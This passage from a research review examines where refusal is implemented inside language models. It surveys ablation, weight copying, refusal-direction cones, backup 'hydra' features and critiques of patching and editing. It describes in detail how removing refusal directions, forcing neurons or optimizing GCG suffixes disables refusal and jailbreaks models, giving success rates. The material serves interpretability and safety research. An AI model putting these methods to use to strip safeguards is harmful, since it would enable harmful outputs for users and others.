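Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract information about harm. They suggest that silencing a head can fail to reveal its importance because other parts of the network make up for the loss. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why silencing misses heads that uniform attention identifies. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and five harmful ones each supply 2 along the refusal direction. A head that gives those five 80 percent of its attention contributes 1.6. Uniform attention lowers this to 0.2, and silencing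 lowers it to 0. If only the lost signal mattered, silencing should do at least as much damage as uniform attention.

Uniform attention may therefore also add something that interferes with refusal, as forcing a neuron to an unusual value does. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods ranked almost entirely different heads highest. Still, if a head matters under only one kind of ablation, that is weak evidence that refusal needs it.

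Other searches have not found a compact set of heads. *ASGuard* (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and found important heads scattered across early and late layers, though it used a lenient threshold that counted every head with a score above zero. Kwon used a stricter test, requiring an ablation to turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without similar damage to replies on harmless prompts. No attention head or layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B passed. In the larger Phi-3-medium, ablating attention in the first of 40 layers lowered refusal from 100 to 69 percent on 16 prompts, while ablating it in other layers had little effect. Kwon did not test MLPs, so refusal in these models could still depend on a compact set of MLP neurons.

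Refusal may depend on an attention head even if safety training made its changes elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues combined the attention weights of a base model with all the other weights of its safety-trained version, and this hybrid was almost as safe as the fully trained model. The base model's attention apparently already moves the information that refusal uses, so most of what safety training added must be in other weights.

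### Moving weights between models

*Localizing Safety Alignment* tests the same question in the opposite direction, by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. It uses one pair based on Qwen and one based on Llama, and each model has 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test prompts are requests that the safety-trained model refuses and the other answers, so a model with copied weights could in principle refuse anywhere from none to all of them.

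In the largest test, on the Qwen-based pair, copying all MLP weights produced refusals on 61 of 100 harmful requests, while copying all attention weights produced 8. Smaller tests on both pairs gave the same ranking, with MLP weights transferring at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights. Together with the hybrid that Zhou and colleagues built, this is good evidence that safety training contributes to refusal mostly through changes to MLP weights. The two experiments test different claims, because copying weights into a model without safety training shows how much refusal those weights can produce there, while restoring base weights in a safety-trained model shows whether refusal depends on the changes training made.

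The evidence for particular layers is much weaker. The study divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that increased refusal most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches. But in two of them it tied with other blocks on refusals and was chosen on a secondary criterion, the number of other safe replies. In one of these ties, no block produced any refusals by itself.

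The middle block also transfers only a small part of the behaviour. In the test with 100 harmful requests, it produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next-best block and 4 to 8 for each of the others. As the search added blocks, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last one. Layers 8 to 11 are the best single block to start from, but refusal in this model depends on MLP weights throughout the network.

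In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes reduced refusal. In one Llama search, adding the seventh block cut the number of refusals from 8 to 4 out of 30. The effect of a block therefore depends on which others are already there, so researchers cannot determine each block's share of refusal by testing it separately.

Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The hybrid with 61 correct refusals refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the attention hybrid refused 2. The researchers selected prompts that tend to trigger over-refusal, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. But they suggest that the weights for wanted and unwanted refusals overlap considerably in the Qwen-based pair. The Llama-based hybrid showed no such effect, but it was tested on only five harmless prompts.

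### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. For each candidate direction, they minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

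The first term is low if removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests. The second is low if adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. The third penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless requests when the direction is removed. Directions found this way disabled refusal about as well as the usual direction, but lowered TruthfulQA scores by roughly 40 percent less.

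The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They optimized perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ so that every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

with at least one positive weight would control refusal. With two vectors, this region is a quarter of a plane, and in general it is a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by removing 256 directions sampled from it. In larger cones, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models, so the number five should not be taken too literally.

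All the directions in a cone might influence the same later signal, so finding a cone does not prove that the model has several refusal mechanisms. Perpendicular directions can also interact. Ablating one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute from the altered activation. In the experiments, ablating one refusal direction reduced the presence of a perpendicular one in later layers.

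Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$,

$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\right)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}$ is the activation after ablating $\lambda$. The search enforced this condition approximately and found several directions whose removal still disabled refusal far better than removing random ones, although directions found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together increased the success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual refusal direction. Removing several ordinary refusal directions from different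 layers produced no such gain. This supports the view that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

Having several directions that can each disable refusal when removed may make the model more fragile. If either of two directions could support refusal alone, the model would still refuse after losing one. But suppose each contributes 5 to a total signal of 10, and the model refuses only when the signal is above 6. Removing either direction leaves a signal of 5 and stops refusal, so the second direction adds another way for refusal to fail.

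A model may need special training to have real redundancy, meaning several directions that can each trigger refusal on their own. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that aims to create this redundancy. The method finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, then fine-tunes the model to refuse without it. It repeats these steps several times, always removing every direction found so far.

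Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether an input can reach one of their independent directions. They used GCG to optimize suffixes, adding a term to the objective that rewarded suppressing the direction. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's presence and jailbroke the model on 36 percent of requests, about as often as ablating the direction did. Inputs can therefore affect the direction, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of changing activations by hand. But the suffixes were also optimized to make the model begin by agreeing, so we can't attribute their success to suppressing the direction alone.

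All these directions came from searches with the same target replies, which may have limited their variety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* instead covers different reasons for refusing, computing 11 directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some come from dangerous requests, and others from requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular.

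Adding the directions produced very similar behaviour. In Gemma, each of the 11 raised refusal to at least 92 percent on prompts the model should refuse and at least 93 percent on prompts it should answer. The refusals differed in style. For example, some gave a legal warning and others a reminder that the model has no body. An analyst who only added directions would conclude that they were interchangeable.

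Removing them gave a different result. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A shared component could explain why the mixture works so much better. Suppose each of the 11 directions has length one, with half its squared length from a part common to all of them and half from a unique part perpendicular to everything else. Any two directions then have a similarity of 0.5, close to the observed values. Removing one direction removes only half the squared length of a signal along the common part. Averaging all 11 keeps the common part but shrinks the unique parts, so the mixed direction has a squared similarity of $0.5/(0.5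 + 0.5/11) \approx 0.92$ with the common part. Removing the mixed direction therefore leaves only about 8 percent of the signal's squared length.

The study's analysis of sparse-autoencoder features also points to a shared core, plus a larger number of features specific to certain categories. But the low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with the much stronger effect that Arditi and colleagues got from one direction, and with the study's own finding that removing a safety-derived direction suppressed most safety-style refusals. The study estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, so poor estimates may explain part of the gap.

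### Where removing one direction works and where it fails

Reblitz-Richardson had found that dozens of heads write the refusal signal in OLMo-3-7B, but an edit that stopped the weights from writing to a single direction reduced refusals on a held-out set of harmful requests from 57.5 percent to zero. Refusal in this model is localized to one direction but distributed over many components, as in the invented model with 100 attention heads.

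The same edit lowered refusal in two other models, from 100 percent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced Llama's accuracy on 48 moral judgment questions from 75 to 60.4 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 75 percent. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to carry information that the model also uses for other judgments.

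The way researchers remove a direction also matters. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction from OLMo's activations at a single layer, without editing the weights, the model refused 78 of 100 requests, up from 62. It refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed none of these decisions. The direction therefore affects refusal, but removing it at one layer does not stop the model from refusing, perhaps because later layers write to it again.

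GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the most resistant. Reblitz-Richardson tried three directions on held-out requests:

- The direction from the end of the prompt turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers.
- The direction from the last token of the reasoning changed none.
- The average direction over the whole reasoning removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

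Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that refusal in GPT-OSS is distributed. That may be right, but failing to find a direction does not prove that none exists. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search might find a direction that averaging misses, and the mixed direction shows how much the choice of prompts can matter.

The decision may also be spread over time more than over components. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the model's reasoning. The model refused in all 7 cases when the argument was that a harmless request was dangerous. It answered in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated, when the argument was that a harmful request was acceptable. These small samples suggest that the model can still change its decision after the prompt ends. Removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt may therefore have little effect, because the reasoning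 can produce a refusal again.

### Sets of components and their backups

Refusal could depend on a set of components even if no single member is necessary. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports a sparse set of this kind in models that have had only pretraining. The set could produce refusals when run alone, and ablating it lowered refusal to between 0 and 0.63 percent. Models were much less harmful after ablation of the same number of random components than after ablation of the set. Testing both what the set can do alone and what happens without it provides stronger evidence than either test would by itself.

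Testing the individual members of a set is harder. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) starts with a set of components through which an intervention can bypass refusal, then leaves one component at a time out of the intervention and measures how much less often the bypass works. This identifies the components that the bypass depends on, which may not be the ones that refusal depends on. In the second invented model, an intervention that forces a single neuron fails if that neuron is left out, but the model still refuses normally when the neuron is removed.

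Ablation tests can also miss a component that becomes active only after another is gone. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for such backups among sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful prompt, they started with features close to the refusal direction and narrowed them to a smaller set whose ablation made the model answer. Ablating these sets worked on 33 percent of 861 prompts in Gemma and 70 percent in Llama. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features worked on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

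In Gemma, 1,656 of the 2,538 selected features had been inactive on the prompts for which they seemed critical, as had 77 of the 110 in Llama. When the researchers left these features out of the ablation, the number of successes fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Ablating a feature changes nothing if it stays inactive, so ablating the active features had apparently switched some of the inactive ones on, and these then helped to preserve refusal. Prakash and colleagues call them hydra features.

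It is less certain that these features are a real backup for refusal. In Llama, 74 percent of the redundant features became active on system tokens, nearly always on the marker that begins the text. That marker comes before the request and cannot attend to it, so its activations are the same whether the request is harmful or harmless. A feature that activates there therefore cannot be a second detector of harm. It could still provide a constant push towards refusal, or it could be a side effect of disturbing a token that many later tokens attend to.

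The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better. Its redundant features activated on a wider range of tokens, and forcing them on at the beginning of the text made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it. However, the descriptions of many of these features were about punctuation or programming, and autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features. Repeating the experiment with other autoencoders would show whether the redundancy is in the model or comes from the particular autoencoders used.

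### Comparing the interventions

The table gives the sense of "localized" that each main result supports.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | Seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models | Forced one MLP neuron to an unusual value | 91.7% average attack success | One component as a point of failure, not as the site of refusal |
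| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Made one head attend equally to all earlier tokens | Attack success rose from 4% to 64% | Localization by component, under one type of ablation |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Two pairs of 7–8B models | Copied weights from a safety-trained model | 61 of 100 refusals from MLPs, 8 from attention (one pair) | Localization in MLP weights, only weakly in layers 8–11 |
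| *SafeEvo* | Models with only pretraining | Ablated a sparse set of components | Refusal fell to 0–0.63% | Localization in a set of components |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 | Removed optimized directions | Refusal cones with up to five dimensions | Localization in a small group of directions |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Three 7–9B models | Removed one of 11 directions, or a mixed one | The mixed direction removed 69.5–87.1% of refusals | Localization in a shared direction, with other parts specific to categories |
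| Prakash and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B | Ablated sets of features | Many ablations failed without initially inactive features | Redundancy among features |
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3-7B | Stopped the weights from writing to one direction | Refusal fell from 57.5% to zero | Localization by direction, not by component |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Removed one direction | At most 4% of refusals became coherent answers | No localization in any direction tested |

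In Llama-3.1-8B, forcing one neuron far past zero disables refusal, but just over half of the model's refusals remain after researchers remove the refusal direction, and some features become active only when others are gone. These results seem incompatible, but they can all hold if many parts of the model contribute to refusal. Removing one direction may then leave enough of those parts to sustain refusal, while forcing the neuron can cancel what the other parts contribute. If the neuron were the only source of refusal, the backup features would have nothing to add. The three studies used different prompts and judges, so this account still needs a test in which the same researchers remove the neuron, remove the direction and force the neuron on the same requests.

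## Where the inference from input to mechanism fails

A suffix may stop a model from refusing and also weaken some internal signal. Even if researchers measure both effects correctly, the model's ordinary refusals may not depend on that signal. The interventions that researchers use to check for this dependence can also mislead them.

### The cheapest way to lower the loss

A search keeps whatever lowers its loss, and the easiest change may have little to do with how the model handles ordinary requests. Suppose a model refuses when it detects harm. A suffix could stop the refusal by hiding the harm, which would take 15 well-chosen tokens, or by making the model lose track of the request, which would take four. GCG will usually find the shorter suffix first. An analyst who traced its effects would learn how the model tracks requests, and could easily mistake that for the refusal mechanism.

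Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, optimized suffixes for several Gemma 3 models and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, reached 100 percent, but it had become incoherent. Incoherence was enough for a perfect score because the incoherent replies contained none of the listed phrases.

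A suffix that stops refusals without acting on the model's ordinary refusal mechanism usually also changes replies to harmless requests, as suffixes that encode an answer format do. A stricter check uses borderline requests that, without any suffix, the model refuses in one wording and answers in another. If the suffix works by weakening a component that matters for ordinary refusals, that component's activity should also differ between the two wordings.

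Researchers can also penalize the suspected route and repeat the search. If the new suffixes succeed about as often by other means, the first route was only the easiest to find. It still matters for defence, because real attackers will find it too.

### Many internal states, one reply

Very different internal changes can produce the same reply, so a change that produces the right reply may be weak evidence of where the model normally computes it. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness instead of refusal. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

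Shifting the output of those heads towards "true" improved the model's answers on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. The same kind of shift, tested on 16 random selections of 16 heads each, often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The difference was highly significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and most researchers would take it as good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

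Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with edits optimized by a preference-training method restricted to the heads being edited. Optimized edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as unrestricted training, but optimized edits at the random heads were often just as good. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched unrestricted training, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

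The first comparison put the random heads at a disadvantage. The size and direction of each shift came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probes probably also received poor shifts. Studies of refusal can make the same mistake by comparing a carefully optimized intervention at a favoured site with a crude one elsewhere. A fair control applies the same search effort to every site. Kazemi and colleagues came close to this when they used one procedure to select both neurons and residual-stream coordinates, and the coordinates did much worse.

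Ablation has a related problem, because the information a researcher tries to remove may also exist elsewhere in the activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A network stores a quantity $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a newly trained probe can read $y$ from the second copy. The network fails at its task if later layers use the first copy, but its performance doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$, because $y$ was available throughout.

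Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Removing the probe's direction lowered one bracket-tracking network's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In 58 of 60 runs across several tasks and architectures, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy, but less than 3 percent when Jiang instead removed random subspaces of the same size. One of these models had lost only 0.02 percent on a task after Jiang removed a single direction, so that direction's information had seemed not to matter.

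The corresponding check for refusal is to remove the refusal direction and train a new probe for harmfulness on the altered activations. If the new probe works, a drop in refusals shows that later layers depend on that direction, but not that the model has lost its information about harm. A small drop is also ambiguous, because the same information may have survived in other directions. This could be why Reblitz-Richardson saw little effect from removing single directions from GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe, however, cannot detect information that the model encodes non-linearly.

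### Extreme inputs and ordinary behaviour

Optimized inputs often push a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that this can make feature visualization badly misleading. They built image classifiers in which a unit responds to one thing in photographs while its visualization shows something else.

Their fooling circuit combines three signals. Unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. A small added classifier $E$ outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a visualization run. Three further units then compute

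$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $k$ is a large constant. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualization, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit $A$ therefore detects feathers in every photograph, but a researcher who searches for its preferred input will get a picture of a donut.

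The classifier's task is easy because a visualization starts as random noise and never looks like a photograph. It classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues installed the circuit throughout the last layer of a standard network, which changed all of that layer's visualizations but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Gibberish suffixes are also easy to distinguish from ordinary text, so a similar circuit should be possible in a language model.

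A second method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that activate only above the level photographs reach. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These networks had been built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They visualized each output class and compared the network's activations on that image with its activations on photographs. On their scale, 1 was the average similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 was the average between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat differed from those for photographs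 of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of other things did.

This is strong evidence that visualizations can produce the right output through unusual intermediate processing. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a visualization may have unusual textures. But the mismatch extended into middle layers that earlier research had associated with parts of objects, and a faithful picture of a cat should resemble a real cat in those layers.

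Geirhos and colleagues also proved how little an extreme input can guarantee. Suppose a researcher knows the highest and lowest values of a function $f$ and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee better results than the midpoint, because for any method there is another function with the same extremes on which it does no better.

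Knowing that the function always increases does not help much. Two functions can both increase from 0 to 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, with one staying near 0 until just before the end and the other jumping to nearly 1 at the start. Their extremes are identical, but at 0.5 one is close to 0 and the other is close to 1. The extremes determine the values in between only under very strong assumptions, for instance that the function is a straight line in one variable.

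The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a typical visualization is wrong. A researcher who also collects natural examples and moderately activating inputs has more information than the theorem assumes. Still, the theorem applies to suffixes in much the same way. A suffix that makes the model almost certain to agree shows one extreme of its behaviour, but this does not guarantee anything about what determines whether the model refuses plain requests.

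The layer-by-layer comparison is easy to adapt to check whether a suffix takes the same route as ordinary failures of refusal. Most models answer some harmful requests without any attack. Researchers can compare the activations on those requests with the activations on requests the model answers only when a suffix is added, using random suffixes of the same length as a baseline. If the two sets of activations are similar only in the last layers, the suffix probably takes a different route. Similarity in earlier layers as well would not prove that the route is the same. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm hypotheses about it, and the same advice makes sense for suffixes.

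### Interventions that open an unused pathway

An intervention inside the network can also create a state that no ordinary input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this problem in activation patching along a single direction. This kind of patch changes the activation $h_x$ for one input so that its projection on a direction $v$ matches the projection for another input $x'$:

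$$h' = h_x + \left[v \cdot (h_{x'} - h_x)\right] v$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, then computes the output as 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second and 1 times the third. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected, because its weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

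Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, so the patch is a complete success by the usual standard, even though it left the value that carries the signal unchanged. The disconnected value supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate the dormant value.

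Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The researchers used optimization to find directions that carry the order of the two names, one in an MLP and one in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100 percent mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

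| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the part of the direction that later layers cannot read was removed. Replacing the whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. A patch along one direction is suspicious when it has a far larger effect than a patch of the entire component. A search still found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which shows that a search can find an apparent mechanism in a component that has learned nothing.

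Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the optimization method in question, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test to the third hidden value of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and find that this true mechanism would also count as an illusion. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes along that line cancel out in the output. Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

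The result depends on the length of the remainder. If the patch uses the same direction scaled to length one, as in the experiments by Makelov and colleagues, the output is 5 again. But the remainder of the misleading direction lies along the same line, so it also produces 5. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not their exact example. The test is more informative for a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

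Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can exaggerate small effects. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 percent and a patch lowers it to 50.25 percent, the measure is about 50 percent even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection that several components often contribute to one answer. Three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

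Both groups agree that the residual-stream direction is real. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the residual stream changed about 70 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for the MLP. The groups still disagree, largely about what to call a direction that affects the output only when someone patches it. Whatever it is called, such a direction is poor evidence of how a model ordinarily refuses.

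Makelov and colleagues recommend confirming results with other kinds of evidence and working in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass it at a given token. Most work on the refusal direction already uses the residual stream. Researchers who optimize directions inside an MLP should take more care, and at least patch the whole MLP for comparison.

### Where information is and where editing works

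A similar gap exists between finding information in a network and changing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* describes a direct test with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. The researchers used causal tracing to locate each fact. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a city, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that alters MLP weights in one layer, to change the fact.

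Tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed, though edits should work best at the traced location if that is where the model stores the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edit success correlated slightly negatively with the tracing result (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

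The researchers tried four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 percent of the variance in any of them. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses, which suggests that part of the mismatch arises because the two methods test different things. Tracing looks for where the model carries a fact during one forward pass, while editing tests where a change would alter the answer. Because information builds up over many layers, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute.

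Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that an edit can succeed by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. In GPT2-XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with an intervention on a single direction. The intervention had almost no effect once they removed the disconnected part of that direction. Wu and colleagues object that, in a related experiment from the same study, each direction was optimized and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only return the answer it was optimized to return.

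Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, partly defend localization. They confirmed that edits guided by a component's effect on the output often do no better than updating the whole model. But they got better results by first identifying an intermediate step in the model's computation. For facts about athletes, they found the layers where a probe rapidly got better at reading the athlete's sport, and edited only the MLPs in those layers.

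Across two Gemma models and one Llama model, these edits held up better than other kinds of edit when the researchers asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form. When the researchers tried to undo the edits by retraining the models on half of the original facts, the models also recovered less of the other half. Localization can therefore help with editing if it identifies what a component does, instead of only how much it affects the answer.

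The relationship between tracing and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports that tracing and editing success correlated strongly across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33).

An edit that disables refusal on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights implement refusal. A better test is to make the same kind of edit at every other layer, then check whether refusal returns after rewording the requests and briefly retraining the model. If the edit is no more effective or durable than edits elsewhere, its success is little help in locating where the model implements refusal.

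### Suppressing refusal everywhere or at one site

To investigate whether refusal is localized, Cakar and colleagues optimized suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat to suppress the refusal direction in different parts of the network, then tested them on new harmful requests. Suffixes optimized to suppress the direction at every layer and token position succeeded on 91 percent of requests, compared with 84 percent for those targeting a single layer and position. Cakar and colleagues suggest this means that refusal is distributed over the forward pass.

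These percentages count replies without a typical refusal phrase. Two classifiers also judged whether each reply was harmful, and their results look very different from these percentages.

| Condition | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suppression at one site | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| One layer, all positions | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
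| One position, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All layers and positions | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

In the first row, where no suffix was used, phrase matching counted 39 percent of replies as successful attacks, although neither judge found any of them harmful. A reply without a stock refusal phrase may be a refusal in other words, a harmless answer or nonsense. Phrase matching also misses harmful answers that happen to include words such as "I cannot". Cakar and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error.

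The harm judges do not support the claimed advantage. Llama Guard rated the widest version slightly higher than the single-site version (0.09 against 0.06), and HarmBench rated it slightly lower (0.01 against 0.04). These rates are too low for either difference to mean much.

The suffixes evidently removed the usual refusal phrases much more often than they got the model to do what the user had asked. Phrase matching could still be the right measure of refusal if the model had stopped refusing but lacked the knowledge to give harmful answers. The last row makes this unlikely as a general explanation. After ablation of the refusal direction, the same model gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests, so it was often able to answer them.

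Even if the wider target's advantage were reliable, it would have several explanations. Cakar and colleagues grant that a wider target may simply guide the search better. The two intermediate versions also did worse than the single site on phrase matching, which fits poorly with the idea that wider suppression works better. Each figure comes from one suffix, and independent runs of the same search can differ considerably, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.84 could be partly luck.

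A refusal signal can appear at many layers of the residual stream even if only one component produces it. Suppose a single attention head in layer 12 writes the entire signal. Later layers only add to the stream, so the signal remains there unless something cancels it, and a researcher could measure it at every layer from 12 to the last. Suppressing the signal at many layers might then help the search for an adversarial input, even though one head produced it.

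A more direct experiment would start with suffixes that produce harmful answers according to a reliable judge. For each suffix, researchers could restore the refusal signal at one site at a time. If restoring it at one early site brings refusal back, the attack depends on suppression there, even if the search targeted many sites. They could also compare suffixes optimized against one site with suffixes optimized against many, choosing ones that reduce the signal at the original site by the same amount. If those optimized against many sites still worked better over many runs, that would be reasonable evidence that suppression elsewhere matters.

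Every study that uses phrase matching should report the score without a suffix and have people read a sample of the replies. With a harm judge and a separate coherence check, researchers could distinguish compliance from unusually worded refusals and incoherent replies.

### What a failed search can show

Cakar and colleagues also found that larger models were harder to attack. Their suffixes succeeded on 57.7 percent of requests to the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 33.6 percent to the 4-billion model and none to the 12-billion model. They did not test the 27-billion model. They suggest that larger models may represent safety in a more distributed way, which would make it harder to suppress.

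The experiment does not test this idea directly. The suffixes came from a different search method, which targeted the model's output rather than the refusal direction, and the researchers again scored replies by phrase matching. They had limited computing power, so a longer search might have succeeded. They also note that Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, roughly twice that of Llama 3, which makes the search harder. Since all Gemma 3 models share this vocabulary, it cannot by itself explain why the larger ones resisted more, though differences in safety training might.

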